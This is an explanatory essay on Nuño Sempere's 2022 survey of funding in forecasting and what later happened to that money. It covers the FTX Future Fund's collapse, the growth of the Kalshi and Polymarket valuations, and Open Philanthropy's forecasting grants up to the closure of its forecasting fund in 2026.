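# Nuño Sempere's 2022 survey of money in forecasting, and what happened to that money

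## What the survey recorded

*Tracking the money flows in forecasting* is a blog post that the forecaster Nuño Sempere published on 6 November 2022. It lists 27 organisations involved in forecasting, from a gambling company worth about $20 billion to an old website where people log their own guesses. For most of them, Sempere gives a rough dollar figure and a few lines on the good the organisation does, which he calls its social value. Much of the non-commercial money on the list came from two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund collapsed that same month.

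Sempere was then a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting and writes software for estimation. He also forecast with a small team called Samotsvety and wrote a forecasting newsletter that gathered a few thousand subscribers. According to his online profile, he now runs Sentinel, a team that tries to anticipate and respond to large-scale risks.

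### Forecasting and its funders in 2022

Judgmental forecasting means using human judgment (or, more recently, AI) to put probabilities on future events that data alone cannot settle, and then scoring the results. For example, no statistical series can settle whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine this year, but a person can put the probability at 2% and check the outcome when the year ends. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and averages the result over many questions. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on that question, while one who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

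A forecasting platform is a website that collects probability forecasts and combines them, usually without betting. Metaculus, for example, weights people's forecasts by their past performance, and its staff argue that the pooled number is more accurate than any single model or expert. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 30 cents, one can read the price as a 30% chance that the event will happen. Some of these markets use play money. Those that use real money have to deal with regulators, chiefly the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in the United States.

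A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The term comes from the research of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Samotsvety had a claim to the title as a group because it had won the CSET-Foretell tournament with a relative Brier score that the blogger Scott Alexander described as "around twice as good as the next-best team".

Little forecasting makes money outside the betting companies. Funding for the rest came largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to do the most good with given resources. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It backed forecasting for practical reasons. It said its largest grant to Metaculus was meant to provide better planning tools for itself, its grantees and others, in areas such as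 extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens.

The FTX Future Fund launched in late February 2022 with money from the crypto exchange FTX, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Some of that money went out through regranting, in which a fund gives outside individuals budgets from which to recommend grants. According to the Future Fund's first public update, more than 100 regrantors had budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The staff screened each recommended grant, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and typically decided within 72 hours. The fund also ran an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants. The staff preferred regranting because it took less than half as much of their time per dollar.

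### The post and its entries

The list began as what Sempere calls a "breadth first" evaluation, a quick look at the whole field before a close look at any part of it. He has posted other quick evaluations on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, including evaluations of longtermist organisations (groups concerned with the far future) in 2021 and of ten billionaires in October 2022. He knew that some people dislike the genre, and at the top of the post he tells readers who want quality and polish to skip the post or look only at the money.

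The EA Forum copy, with the same text, went up on 9 November, three days after the blog version. Sempere mentioned the survey only briefly in his Substack newsletter. The *Forecasting Newsletter for October 2022* leaves it out. The next issue, *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022* (Sempere, 2023), came out on 7 January and includes a link to the survey and two sentences about it.

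Seventeen of the 27 entries appear under "larger entities", and nearly all of these have three labelled parts covering what the organisation is, its monetary value and its social value. The ten smaller ones get a short paragraph each. A summary table at the top gives a money figure for 23 entries and a dash for the other four. The figures include stock-market values, venture capital raised, grants received and Sempere's own guesses at what a group might be worth. He calls the result a ranking, but the table is only loosely ordered by money. Gnosis, a crypto project whose tokens were worth $230 million, comes last.

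Ten of the entries give a fair idea of the whole.

| Organisation | What it did in 2022 | Money | Sempere on its social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | About $6M in grants | Among the EA groups best able to hire and grow; reasonably strong community |
| Good Judgment | Superforecasters' forecasts, training, a public platform | $3M to $50M (guessed valuation) | Spread awareness of superforecasting; lasting effect of training unclear |
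| Tetlock's research group | Academic research | $1M to $20M (guess) | Started the current field; newer work on existential risk mostly unpublished |
| INFER | Forecasting platform for US technology policy | About $2M a year in grants (guess) | Valuable if it sways government decisions; hard to judge from outside |
| Epoch | Research on AI progress | About $2M in grants | Has usefully informed some Open Philanthropy decisions |
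| Swift Centre | Public forecasts by a paid team | $2M in grants | Leads to better decisions; still getting up to speed |
| Manifold | Play-money prediction market | About $2M in early funding | Very usable site; value depends on growth |
| Sage | Forecasting tools and research | $700,000 in grants | No verdict; most of the money still unspent |
| Kalshi | Real-money prediction market under CFTC regulation | About $30M in venture capital | Probably negative so far; could turn strongly positive |
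| Polymarket | Crypto prediction market | About $4M in venture capital | Markets of public interest on politics, COVID and Ukraine |

The remaining seventeen entries vary widely. They include Flutter Entertainment, which owns the bookmakers Betfair and Paddy Power, and Nathan Young, an individual with 6,000 Twitter followers and a grant to build a website for writing forecasting questions. Some entries also overlap. Cultivate Labs is listed separately as a software company, but INFER and Good Judgment's public platform both ran on its software, so part of what a funder gave to one entry may have become revenue for another.

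The social value column is the most personal part of the survey, with Sempere giving his impressions in entries that run from a sentence to a paragraph. Among the prediction markets, he judged Kalshi most harshly. The CFTC had withdrawn its permission from PredictIt, an older political market, and had fined Polymarket and barred it from operating in the United States. Sempere thought Kalshi had probably contributed to both decisions, so he rated its impact so far as probably negative. The only reason he gives for this suspicion is that both companies were Kalshi's competitors.

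Sempere ended by sketching three ways a forecasting project might do good. It can sell people something they want, such as a bet or a hedge against a loss. It can publish odds on important events, which puts pressure on governments and companies to make better decisions. Or it can build tools that decision-makers use themselves. He was most hopeful about the tools, which his own employer, QURI, also worked on. He said the point needed more elaboration than he gave it.

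### Who paid

Sempere arranged the survey by recipient and did not add up the money by funder. In a short closing note, he writes that FTX's troubles may well mean less money for altruistic forecasting projects, though other funders may want to step in.

| Funder | Recipients, in millions of dollars | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | ARLIS, the University of Maryland laboratory that hosts INFER, about 8; Metaculus 5.5; Tetlock's group at least 2; Epoch about 2 | About 17.5 |
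| FTX Future Fund | Swift Centre 2; Manifold 1; Sage 0.7; Social Science Prediction Platform 0.492; Global Guessing 0.33; Confido 0.19; Nathan Young 0.182 | About 4.9 |

These sums come from the survey's incomplete figures, so neither is the total that the funder gave to forecasting. They also cover different periods, since the Future Fund had existed for little more than eight months, while Open Philanthropy had supported Metaculus since 2019. The Manifold money was an investment, and the other payments were grants.

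Open Philanthropy had put large amounts into four institutions, while the Future Fund had spread less than a third as much over seven recipients, several of them new or very small. Only the Swift Centre and Manifold received $1 million or more from the Future Fund. Sempere labelled about $3.9 million of the Future Fund's $4.9 million as regranting. Other donors gave much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, had given $346,000 to the Social Science Prediction Platform, a site where academics forecast the results of upcoming papers, and two smaller EA funds had given Metaculus a combined $373,000.

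The largest figure in the table, the grant to ARLIS, is also the least reliable. The grant was for two years and two platforms, one of which was INFER (hence the estimate of $2 million a year), and Sempere was puzzled that so little of it seemed to have been spent. Two months later, in the newsletter, he called INFER the most out-of-place entry on his list. He had seen new hires, new teams and more contests after the Metaculus grant, but nothing comparable after the larger grant to ARLIS. He allowed that there could be innocent reasons, including slow spending, university overheads, or activity in government circles that he did not follow. Without ARLIS, Open Philanthropy's total falls to about $9.5 million, still nearly twice the Future Fund's.

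Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, confirms the amount of the $5.5 million award and dates it to May 2022. The survey omits two grants that Open Philanthropy lists, $100,000 to Metaculus for a tournament on AI and $75,500 to Good Judgment for forecasts about COVID-19. Together they would add 1% to the survey's total.

The obvious omission from the FTX total is QURI itself. Sempere's entry lists about $780,000 in grants to the institute, "maybe a bit more", without naming the donors in the text. The EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page lists over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund as of June 2022, which comes to at least $850,000. Including the $200,000 would raise the Future Fund's total to about $5.1 million.

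### Corrections from readers, and Sempere's own interests

Readers of the EA Forum copy pointed out further gaps. One thought Sempere had missed a few of the newer grants listed on the Future Fund's website under "epistemic institutions". Another found that reader's link dead and posted an archived copy. A third comment mentioned the AI Worldview Prize, a contest the Future Fund had announced for arguments about the future of AI. The prize was on neither list, and by then it was in doubt.

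In June the Future Fund had counted 21 grants, worth about $8 million, under epistemic institutions. That heading covers more than forecasting, and probably includes a grant for surveys of academic experts. If the fund filed its forecasting grants there, the survey missed at most about $3 million of them up to June, and very likely much less. The June count doesn't cover the newer grants, which would have come between June and November.

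Someone from Manifold corrected the company's entry. Sempere had reported $2 million in funding at a valuation of $15 million. The company's own figures were about $2.4 million in investment plus $0.6 million in grants, and a valuation of $22 million after its latest round. Sempere had looked up the $15 million figure, but he guessed that the true valuation was between $10 million and $50 million, a range that includes the company's figure.

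Sempere calls Nathan Young's $182,000 a regrant, but the Future Fund's update lists Young among the people who had sent proposals to the open call. Both may be right, because the same sentence of the update also lists Manifold, which got its $1 million through a regrantor.

Sempere disclosed that he worked for QURI and was a member of Samotsvety, two of the groups he assessed, though the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting* page lists him as one of the three people who mainly started the latter. He assessed both favourably. He wrote that people were starting to use Squiggle, QURI's programming language for estimates, in cost-effectiveness work, and that his own research might move EA towards putting numbers on speculative questions. He valued Samotsvety at $200,000 to $5 million, based on what he thought some funder would pay to keep it alive, but added that he had never tried to find out.

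Sempere did not mention his tie to one of the funders, the Future Fund. His profile says that he spent time in the Bahamas on an FTX-funded fellowship for effective altruists, and that he did "a bunch of work for the FTX Foundation", the Future Fund's parent body, which went to waste when the foundation disappeared. The tie matters little for the dollar figures, most of which anyone could check against public grant pages. It matters more for the social value column, where readers have only Sempere's judgment to rely on. One of his few unhedged verdicts there is that forecasts from the Swift Centre, the Future Fund's largest forecasting grantee, "lead to better decisions".

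## Money as a measure of value

Sempere gave three reasons for putting a dollar figure on each organisation. Money is somewhat hard to fake, because a grant or an investment means somebody was willing to pay. The figure is quick to look up or guess, and it is good enough to sort projects into rough size classes, which he set at under $500,000, $500,000 to $5 million, and $5 million to $50 million. He also acknowledged that the money a project raises or spends is not the same as the value it creates.

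A more basic problem is that the money column mixes different types of estimate. Sempere warned readers about this, and the mixing is worse than it first appears.

### One column, several quantities

The summary table has 23 figures, and 22 of them fall into six kinds.

| Quantity | What it measures | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Market capitalisation | Price of one share or crypto token, times the number in existence | Flutter, Gnosis, Augur |
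| Venture capital raised | What investors have paid into a company so far | Kalshi, Polymarket, Hedgehog Markets, Manifold |
| Guessed valuation | Sempere's estimate of what the whole organisation is worth | Cultivate Labs, Good Judgment, Samotsvety, PredictIt |
| Grants received | What donors have given, over any number of years | Metaculus and eight others |
| Grants per year | What donors give in one year | INFER |
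| Prize money | What the organisers had for rewarding forecasters | Replication Markets |

The remaining figure is the $1 million to $20 million for Tetlock's research group. The table lists it as a grant flow, but in the entry Sempere seems to be guessing what the group is worth.

Venture capital figures are easy to misread because a company's valuation differs from the amount it has raised. The valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for a part of it. Investors who pay $2 million for a tenth of a company value it at $20 million. The table lists Manifold at the $2 million it had raised, while its entry gives a valuation of $15 million. Manifold therefore belongs in the middle size class by money raised and in the top class by valuation.

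Grants have a different drawback, because they are also a cost to the donor. If two groups publish equally good forecasts but one needed twice the money, a donor should prefer the cheaper group, yet that group ranks lower. Donors also pay grants before the work is done. Sage, with $700,000, ranks above Confido, with $190,000, although Sage had barely started spending the money.

The argument that money is hard to fake doesn't apply to the guessed valuations, since nobody had offered to pay those sums. The guesses are also too wide for the size classes. Good Judgment's range of $3 million to $50 million covers most of two classes, and of the four guessed valuations in the table, only PredictIt's fits within a single class.

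### The Metaculus and PredictIt sums

Sempere tried once to put a grant-funded organisation on the same scale as a company. He assumed that Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million grant to Metaculus covered two years and that the funder would renew it forever. That gives Metaculus an income of $2.75 million a year.

He then discounted the future payments, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar due in one year is worth 1/1.05 today, or about 95 cents, and a dollar due in two years is worth 1/1.05², or about 91 cents. If the payments never stop, the whole series is worth the annual payment divided by the rate:

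$2.75 million ÷ 0.05 = $55 million

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the result comes from the assumption about renewal. If Open Philanthropy renewed the grant once and then stopped, Metaculus would receive four annual payments, worth about $2.62 million, $2.49 million, $2.38 million and $2.26 million today, or about $9.8 million in total.

One can also give each renewal a probability. The first two years are worth $5.1 million. Discounted at 5% a year, each later two-year grant is worth 1/1.05², or about 0.907, times the one before it. Multiplying by the chance of renewal at each step gives the expected value.

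| Assumption about renewal | Value today |
|---|---|
| Never renewed | $5.1M |
| 50% chance each time | $9.4M |
| Renewed exactly once | $9.8M |
| 90% chance each time | $27.8M |
| Always renewed | $55M |

Even a 10% chance of losing the grant every two years halves the $55 million value, as does raising the discount rate from 5% to 10%. About half of that value comes from payments more than 14 years away, which is a long time to rely on one donor.

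Even if the grants continued, the $55 million would be closer to the present cost of running Metaculus for ever than to the value of what it produces. Investors normally value a company by discounting its profits, what is left after costs, whereas Metaculus would spend its grants on staff and software. The cost and the value would be equal only if the funder got exactly its money's worth. Sempere conceded in a footnote that the method might help with very rough comparisons but that for-profits and nonprofits "really are not the same". He left the $55 million out of the summary table, which lists Metaculus at about $6 million. At $55 million, Metaculus would have ranked above Kalshi's $30 million in venture capital but below the $100 million or more that he thought Kalshi was worth.

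Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand had operated PredictIt since 2014, but by the time Sempere wrote, the CFTC had withdrawn its permission. Quartz reported that the market would have to shut down early in 2023. Sempere thought PredictIt had been worth $5 million to $50 million while it was operating. Traders on Insight Prediction, another site in the survey, gave it an 11% chance of surviving. Multiplying his range by 11% gives $0.55 million to $5.5 million, which he rounded to $0.5 million to $5 million.

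This is an expected value that assumes PredictIt would be worth nothing if it closed and as much as before if it survived.

PredictIt survived, and in September 2025 the CFTC gave its operator, Aristotle, licences for an exchange and a clearinghouse (the body that processes the trades), according to Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Fantasy Sports Firm Underdog Acquires Derivatives Exchange* (2026) reports that Aristotle sold the licensed exchange and clearinghouse to the fantasy sports company Underdog six months later but kept control of PredictIt.

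One surprise of this kind is weak evidence against the 11%, since things with an 11% chance should happen about one time in nine. The other half of the calculation is harder to check, because Aristotle and Underdog didn't disclose the price. But the sale does show that Sempere's method left something out. He counted only the value of the market, which was in danger of closing. PredictIt's owner, Aristotle, had also applied for the licences in late 2021, about a year before the survey, and might have been granted them. By 2026 another company would pay for the licence separately.

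### What became of the prediction markets

Sempere listed Kalshi at the roughly $30 million it had raised, but guessed that it was worth more than $100 million because it was the first prediction market under CFTC regulation. In his December 2025 newsletter, *Feedback loops for forecasting funding* (2025), he reported that Kalshi had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion, double its valuation less than two months earlier. Garcia (2026) reported in *Kalshi locks in $22 billion valuation* that the figure had reached $22 billion by March 2026. On 29 October the company announced another $1 billion round, which valued it at $40 billion including the new cash, according to *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026).

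Kalshi's $40 billion is a valuation and its $30 million is money raised, so the two aren't directly comparable. Cooley, Kalshi's law firm, lists three rounds before October 2026 in *Kalshi Announces $1 Billion Series E* (2025) and *Kalshi Raises $1 Billion Series F* (2026): $300 million in October 2025, $1 billion that December and $1 billion in May 2026. With the October 2026 round, Kalshi raised $3.3 billion in about a year, some 110 times everything it had raised by the time of the survey. The valuation is 400 times the $100 million that Sempere gave as a minimum, but it is consistent with what he wrote because he set no upper limit.

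Polymarket's rise is about as steep. Sempere listed it as having $4 million in venture capital and said he didn't know what it was worth. On 1 September 2026, Dina (2026), in *Trump Jr’s fund 1789 Capital leads a $1bn round*, reported an investment, not yet completed, that would value the company at $21 billion. *1789 Capital Is Leading a ~$1 Billion Polymarket Round* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the existing valuation at about $15 billion. Dong (2026), in a Chinese article on Kalshi's funding, reported that Polymarket was still raising the money at the end of October.

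The 2022 funding figures ranked the two eventual market leaders in the right order, but they didn't indicate how far Polymarket would outgrow Hedgehog Markets. Kalshi had raised the most venture capital of any company on the list, followed by Polymarket with $4 million and Hedgehog with $3.5 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/15/22* (2022), Scott Alexander had praised Hedgehog as the first site he knew of where users could create their own real-money markets, while noting that it had little volume. Four years later, Kalshi and Polymarket together had 93% of prediction market trading, according to The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart*, leaving at most 7% for Hedgehog and everyone else.

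The figures also contained little information about the law, which mattered a great deal to both companies. In May 2024 the CFTC proposed to ban contracts on elections. Alexander responded "RIP Kalshi" in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024). He thought the proposal would take away much of what the company offered. Two and a half years later, traders on Kalshi had bet more than $1.4 billion on the US midterm elections, according to Grigera Naón's *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion* (2026). The CFTC had barred Polymarket from the United States, but approved its return in late 2025. ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) describes the campaign it was running by July 2026 to win over Americans as well-funded.

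Courts could still restrict prediction markets. Sempere's December 2025 newsletter mentions a federal judge's ruling that Kalshi must stop offering its contracts in Nevada. The case is one of several disputes over whether Kalshi's sports markets are gambling under state law, and Sempere expected the question to reach the Supreme Court.

Insight Prediction, the site that supplied the 11%, was founded by the academic Doug Campbell, who once defended it on the EA Forum against the suspicion that it was a scam by saying he had spent 14 months of his life building it. Sempere thought it was worth at least $5 million, with an upper limit of either $50 million or $500 million depending on how the team did over the following year. It seems to have been running in May 2024, when Alexander mentioned that it blocked American users. What happened to it after that is unclear, so there is no good way to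 test Sempere's estimate.

### Commercial worth and social value

All these outcomes test guesses about what a company would be worth to investors, not his notes on social value. His own list includes clear cases where social value and commercial worth differ.

Flutter's value of about $20 billion was the largest figure in the summary table, more than 80 times the next largest. Sempere judged its social value to be low or even negative. Its bookmakers ran some useful markets on elections, but they dealt mostly in sport, and he counted the harm to gambling addicts against them. Addicts' losses are revenue for a bookmaker, so they raise the company's market value.

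Money can also understate the value of forecasting. Anyone can read the Swift Centre's published forecasts without paying, so whatever good they do brings in no revenue. Prediction markets likewise earn nothing from people who look up the odds but never trade. A market valuation leaves out most of the benefit to these people, because investors value a company by what it can charge for.

Gnosis and Augur both started out in crypto prediction markets, and neither did much forecasting by 2022, yet their tokens had market values of $230 million and about $60 million. Sempere followed the Augur figure with "(?!?)" and thought both valuations were probably illusory. A token's market value is its latest trading price multiplied by the number of tokens, but holders might not be able to sell them all at that price. Sempere also called Gnosis the less successful of the two, although its tokens were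 worth almost four times as much. He attributed the higher value to Gnosis's Safe product, which has little to do with forecasting. But Polymarket built its market partly on a contract design from Gnosis, so Polymarket's valuation may include some of what Gnosis contributed to forecasting.

In 2022 Sempere thought Kalshi could become strongly positive if it helped Americans adopt prediction markets and this led to better decisions. The trading volumes are good evidence of adoption. But neither they nor the $40 billion are evidence of better decisions, because Kalshi earns fees whether or not anyone in government looks at its odds. The total also doesn't distinguish between subjects. Dong reports that Kalshi's revenue from everything except sport was running at over $1 billion a year, while total revenue in July, during the World Cup, had been running at over $4 billion a year. The figures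 are for different dates, but they suggest that sport brought in most of the money that month.

The valuations have already drawn new companies into the field. In the same December newsletter, Sempere described a "feeding frenzy", with new prediction markets from companies including Truth Social, *Time* magazine and FanDuel, which Flutter owns.

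## The two philanthropic funders after 2022

Investors put large sums into Kalshi and Polymarket, but forecasting lost one of its two main charitable funders within a week of Sempere's survey. The other, Open Philanthropy, gave more to forecasting for about three years and then closed the fund that made the grants.

### The Future Fund's plan

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion a year, and forecasting was among its interests. Sempere discussed its ideas in the February issue of his *Forecasting Newsletter* (2022). The fund wanted prediction markets with regulatory approval and better methods for forecasting ten or more years ahead. It suggested that superforecasters extend a hundred charts from Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, by up to a century. It also liked the idea of a "superforecasting institute" where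 good forecasters could make a career of forecasting.

Sempere noticed that the fund moved faster than Open Philanthropy, and he hoped it would back small new projects over large established ones. He listed signs to watch for and marked each with a plus or a minus. Crypto prediction markets, good pay for forecasters and newer platforms like Manifold got a plus. Grants to Tetlock's collaborators got a minus, as did the use of older software from Cultivate Labs or the French company Hypermind. Projects that dealt with large bureaucracies got two minuses. He reasoned that funders had already tried the safe options, which had mostly failed. He thought forecasting could be more useful than it was, so he wanted more exploration, though he allowed that large projects with government ties had their place.

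By then, Open Philanthropy had funded nearly everything on the minus side, including Tetlock's research and INFER, which ran on Cultivate Labs software and was aimed at the US government. Good Ventures also lists $121,124 for a Hypermind tournament on AI in March 2021.

The Future Fund's choices were closer to Sempere's preferences. It invested in Manifold, and the survey shows no Future Fund money for Tetlock's group, Cultivate Labs or Hypermind. The Swift Centre planned to forecast trends from Our World in Data, according to the EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* page. The Future Fund had suggested something similar.

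Sempere had also wondered whether the fund could pick good projects while moving so much money so fast. The early evidence was mixed. Global Guessing, a forecasting site that made early forecasts of the invasion of Ukraine, received about $330,000, and by November he thought it was "pretty dormant".

### The collapse

FTX was in difficulty for much of the Future Fund's short life. Vidal-Tomás, Briola and Aste (2023), in *FTX’s downfall and Binance’s consolidation*, trace a sharp fall in FTX's liquidity (its readily available money) to the failure of Terra-Luna, a pair of linked cryptocurrencies. Terra-Luna failed in May 2022, when the Future Fund was less than three months old.

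The public part of the collapse began on 6 November, the date on Sempere's blog post. That day, according to Molly White's newsletter, Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. The holdings were worth more than $500 million, according to the EA Forum post *Sadly, FTX*. Alameda Research, the trading firm of FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, offered to buy all of them at $22 a token, but the two sides reached no deal. Other holders sold, and Alameda spent heavily but failed to keep the price at $22. FTX's customers then withdrew about $5 billion before the exchange stopped paying out.

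FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. They announced it on the EA Forum in a post called *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Sempere's closing remark about FTX's "current troubles" therefore dates from the first hours or days of the crisis. When he posted the survey on the EA Forum on 9 November, White was already writing up the collapse. By 11 November the fund had neither money nor staff, so the remark was out of date.

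### What became of the forecasting grantees

Because of the bankruptcy, some Future Fund grantees never received money they had been promised. Others had been paid but might have to give the money back, since a bankrupt company's estate (its remaining assets, managed for the creditors) can try to recover earlier payments. Payments from about 11 August 2022 onwards were most at risk, but a second type of claim reached back two years, which covered every grant the Future Fund ever made.

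The time limit for these claims has since passed, according to the EA Forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. The post cautions recipients of large grants outside the United States, but describes the risk to them as more hypothetical than real. Among the forecasting grantees, this might apply to Confido, a Czech group.

Some recipients outside forecasting did repay. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several central EA organisations, paid the estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, returned its grant minus legal and administrative costs. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the decision was straightforward because most of the money was unspent and other supporters would fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants.

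Sage still had most of its $700,000 when Sempere wrote, so it could probably have done the same. It is unclear whether Sage did, or whether the Swift Centre did with its $2 million.

More is known about Manifold, which had received FTX money as both an investment and a grant. Alameda received shares in return for the $1 million investment. The regrantor who arranged it offered $250,000 outright and another $750,000 only if Manifold raised the same amount from other investors. The Future Fund had also granted $500,000, which the survey missed, for a charitable offshoot that tied Manifold's play money to real donations. The fund took eight weeks to decide on that grant, instead of its usual two.

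The offshoot grew into Manifund, which runs its own regranting programme. Manifund planned to fund its regrants with other donors' money. By then it had spent only about $120,000 of the FTX grant and had not decided what to do with the rest. It is unclear what happened to the remainder or who now owns Alameda's shares. Manifold itself survived. Ross Dawson's *Prediction markets*, a futurist's guide to the field, notes that the company gave up an experiment with cash prizes in early 2026 and went back to pure play money.

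Open Philanthropy replaced some of the lost money. Its *Sage — Software Tools for Forecasting* records a $550,000 grant to Sage for tools including Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions. A second $550,000 grant paid Sage to explain AI's abilities to the public on the website AI Digest. Together, the two grants exceeded what Sage had received from FTX. The Swift Centre got much less. Open Philanthropy's *Swift Centre — Forecasting Workshops* records $200,000 for workshops with British policymakers, and Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre — Alternative Protein Forecasting* reproduces the entry for a $116,707 contract from Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare team.

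In *The State of Forecasting*, an essay for his Substack, Sempere later wrote that the field had "adjusted after the loss of plentiful FTX money". That seems fair if he meant that the better-known groups carried on. Nathan Young did too, and in April 2026 Sempere praised Young's recent projects, including a dashboard on the risks around Iran, in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*. But one funder did not simply take over from the other. The four grants to Sage and the Swift Centre total $1.4 million, compared with the $4.9 million that the survey attributes to the Future Fund, and the first of those to Sage came 18 months after the collapse.

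### Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants

Most of Open Philanthropy's money went to organisations it already knew. The table lists its main forecasting grants since 2021. The dates and amounts come from Good Ventures and, for April 2023, from Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)*.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | ARLIS | $7.99M | Two forecasting platforms, including INFER |
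| May 2022 | Metaculus | $5.5M | Its platform and services |
| December 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | $6.31M | Research, over three years |
| April 2023 | Metaculus | $3M | Its platform |
| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2.75M | Its platform |
| May 2024 | Sage | $0.55M | Software tools |
| February 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | $10.08M | Research, over three years |

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, became the largest recipient. Its first big award came a month after FTX failed but was probably not a response to the failure, since Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* describes it as a follow-up to planning support from October 2021. The 2025 award raised Open Philanthropy's funding of FRI from about $2.1 million a year to about $3.4 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting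 Research Institute — General Support*, the money was for research on forecasting existential risks, including how to spot early warning signs.

Metaculus got two more platform grants after the one in the survey, each smaller than the one before, and Open Philanthropy lists none after April 2024. Sempere had reached his $55 million figure by assuming indefinite renewal. ARLIS does not appear again after 2021, and INFER now belongs to the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

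For most of this period Open Philanthropy had no forecasting team, and its AI governance staff handled forecasting grants. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* on 19 February that forecasting had become its own focus area, with two full-time employees, Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto. They wanted more decision-makers to use forecasts, and they wanted forecasts to be more accurate on questions that could change decisions. Tereick wrote that the team was still uncertain which type of project was most promising and would probably fund several types. The two also ran Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting.

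By late 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page reported 31 grants totaling more than $44 million. Metaculus and FRI had received about $28 million of that, and ARLIS another $8 million. A commenter on the EA Forum put the 2025 total at $15.9 million, which is plausible but hard to confirm grant by grant. The February award to FRI accounts for $10.08 million of that figure. The identifiable grants from before 2025 come to about $27 million, which leaves about $17 million for 2025 and any older grants missing from that sum.

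### The end of the forecasting fund

The team's last big project was a call for proposals on AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $8 million to $10 million in total, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for work lasting six months to two years. Half of the call was for AI systems that forecast or help with parts of forecasting, such as breaking a vague question into measurable ones. Its examples of existing work include an AI tool for writing estimates in QURI's language, Squiggle. The other half was for "sound reasoning", such as automated fact-checkers and tests of how accurately a model rates the reliability of its own answers.

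The team expected AI forecasters to match the best human ones soon, which would make forecasts much cheaper. It also considered whether the grants might speed up AI progress in general, and decided that at this scale they would probably do more good than harm.

Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It said it would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer projects than planned. The fund stopped operating on 30 March, a little over two years after Tereick's announcement.

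Coefficient Giving has said it will continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI. It has given no public reason for the closure. A general shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, because the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history. At $15.9 million, forecasting would have been under 2% of that.

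The change partly restores the arrangement from before 2024, when staff working on AI made the forecasting grants. Other teams had kept paying for forecasts in their own subjects. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records $1,071,000 from the AI risk area for a panel of experts, and Metaculus received $532,400 from the same area for tournaments. In March 2026, between the notice and the closure, CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised another of the funder's programmes. Its *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026) still listed forecasting among the programme's topics.

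Funding for forecasts about AI should therefore be fairly easy to find. General-purpose platforms and tools are harder to fund, because their developers now have to persuade a fund with a different goal that their work serves that goal better than other applicants' work does. FRI has some time to adapt, since its three-year award lasts until early 2028 if it began in February 2025.

### Sempere's criticism and proposals

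Before the fund closed, Sempere had complained about how this money reached people. In his December 2025 Forecasting newsletter, he wrote that applicants could wait several months for a grant, and that grantmakers had little time for contact with them and "didn't really write a strategy piece" to explain their thinking. He had earlier warned in *The State of Forecasting* that chasing Open Philanthropy's money could be a mistake.

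The complaint about contact is plausible, since the team had only two people, both with other duties. The complaint about strategy is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy published its goals, and the call for proposals describes at length what the team wanted from applicants. But neither explains why FRI should receive many times as much as any maker of tools, the kind of choice Sempere cared about. As for chasing the money, the same December newsletter recommended the AI call to readers, saying that even a half-hearted proposal seemed worthwhile. By the end of February, anyone who took that advice was competing for less money.

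He had a personal stake. In April 2026 he told readers that he felt freer to speak about Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants because a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. His account of the closure is available only to paying subscribers. Disappointment over the grant probably didn't prompt the December criticism, since that came earlier and a grantee has more reason to go easy on a funder than to attack it.

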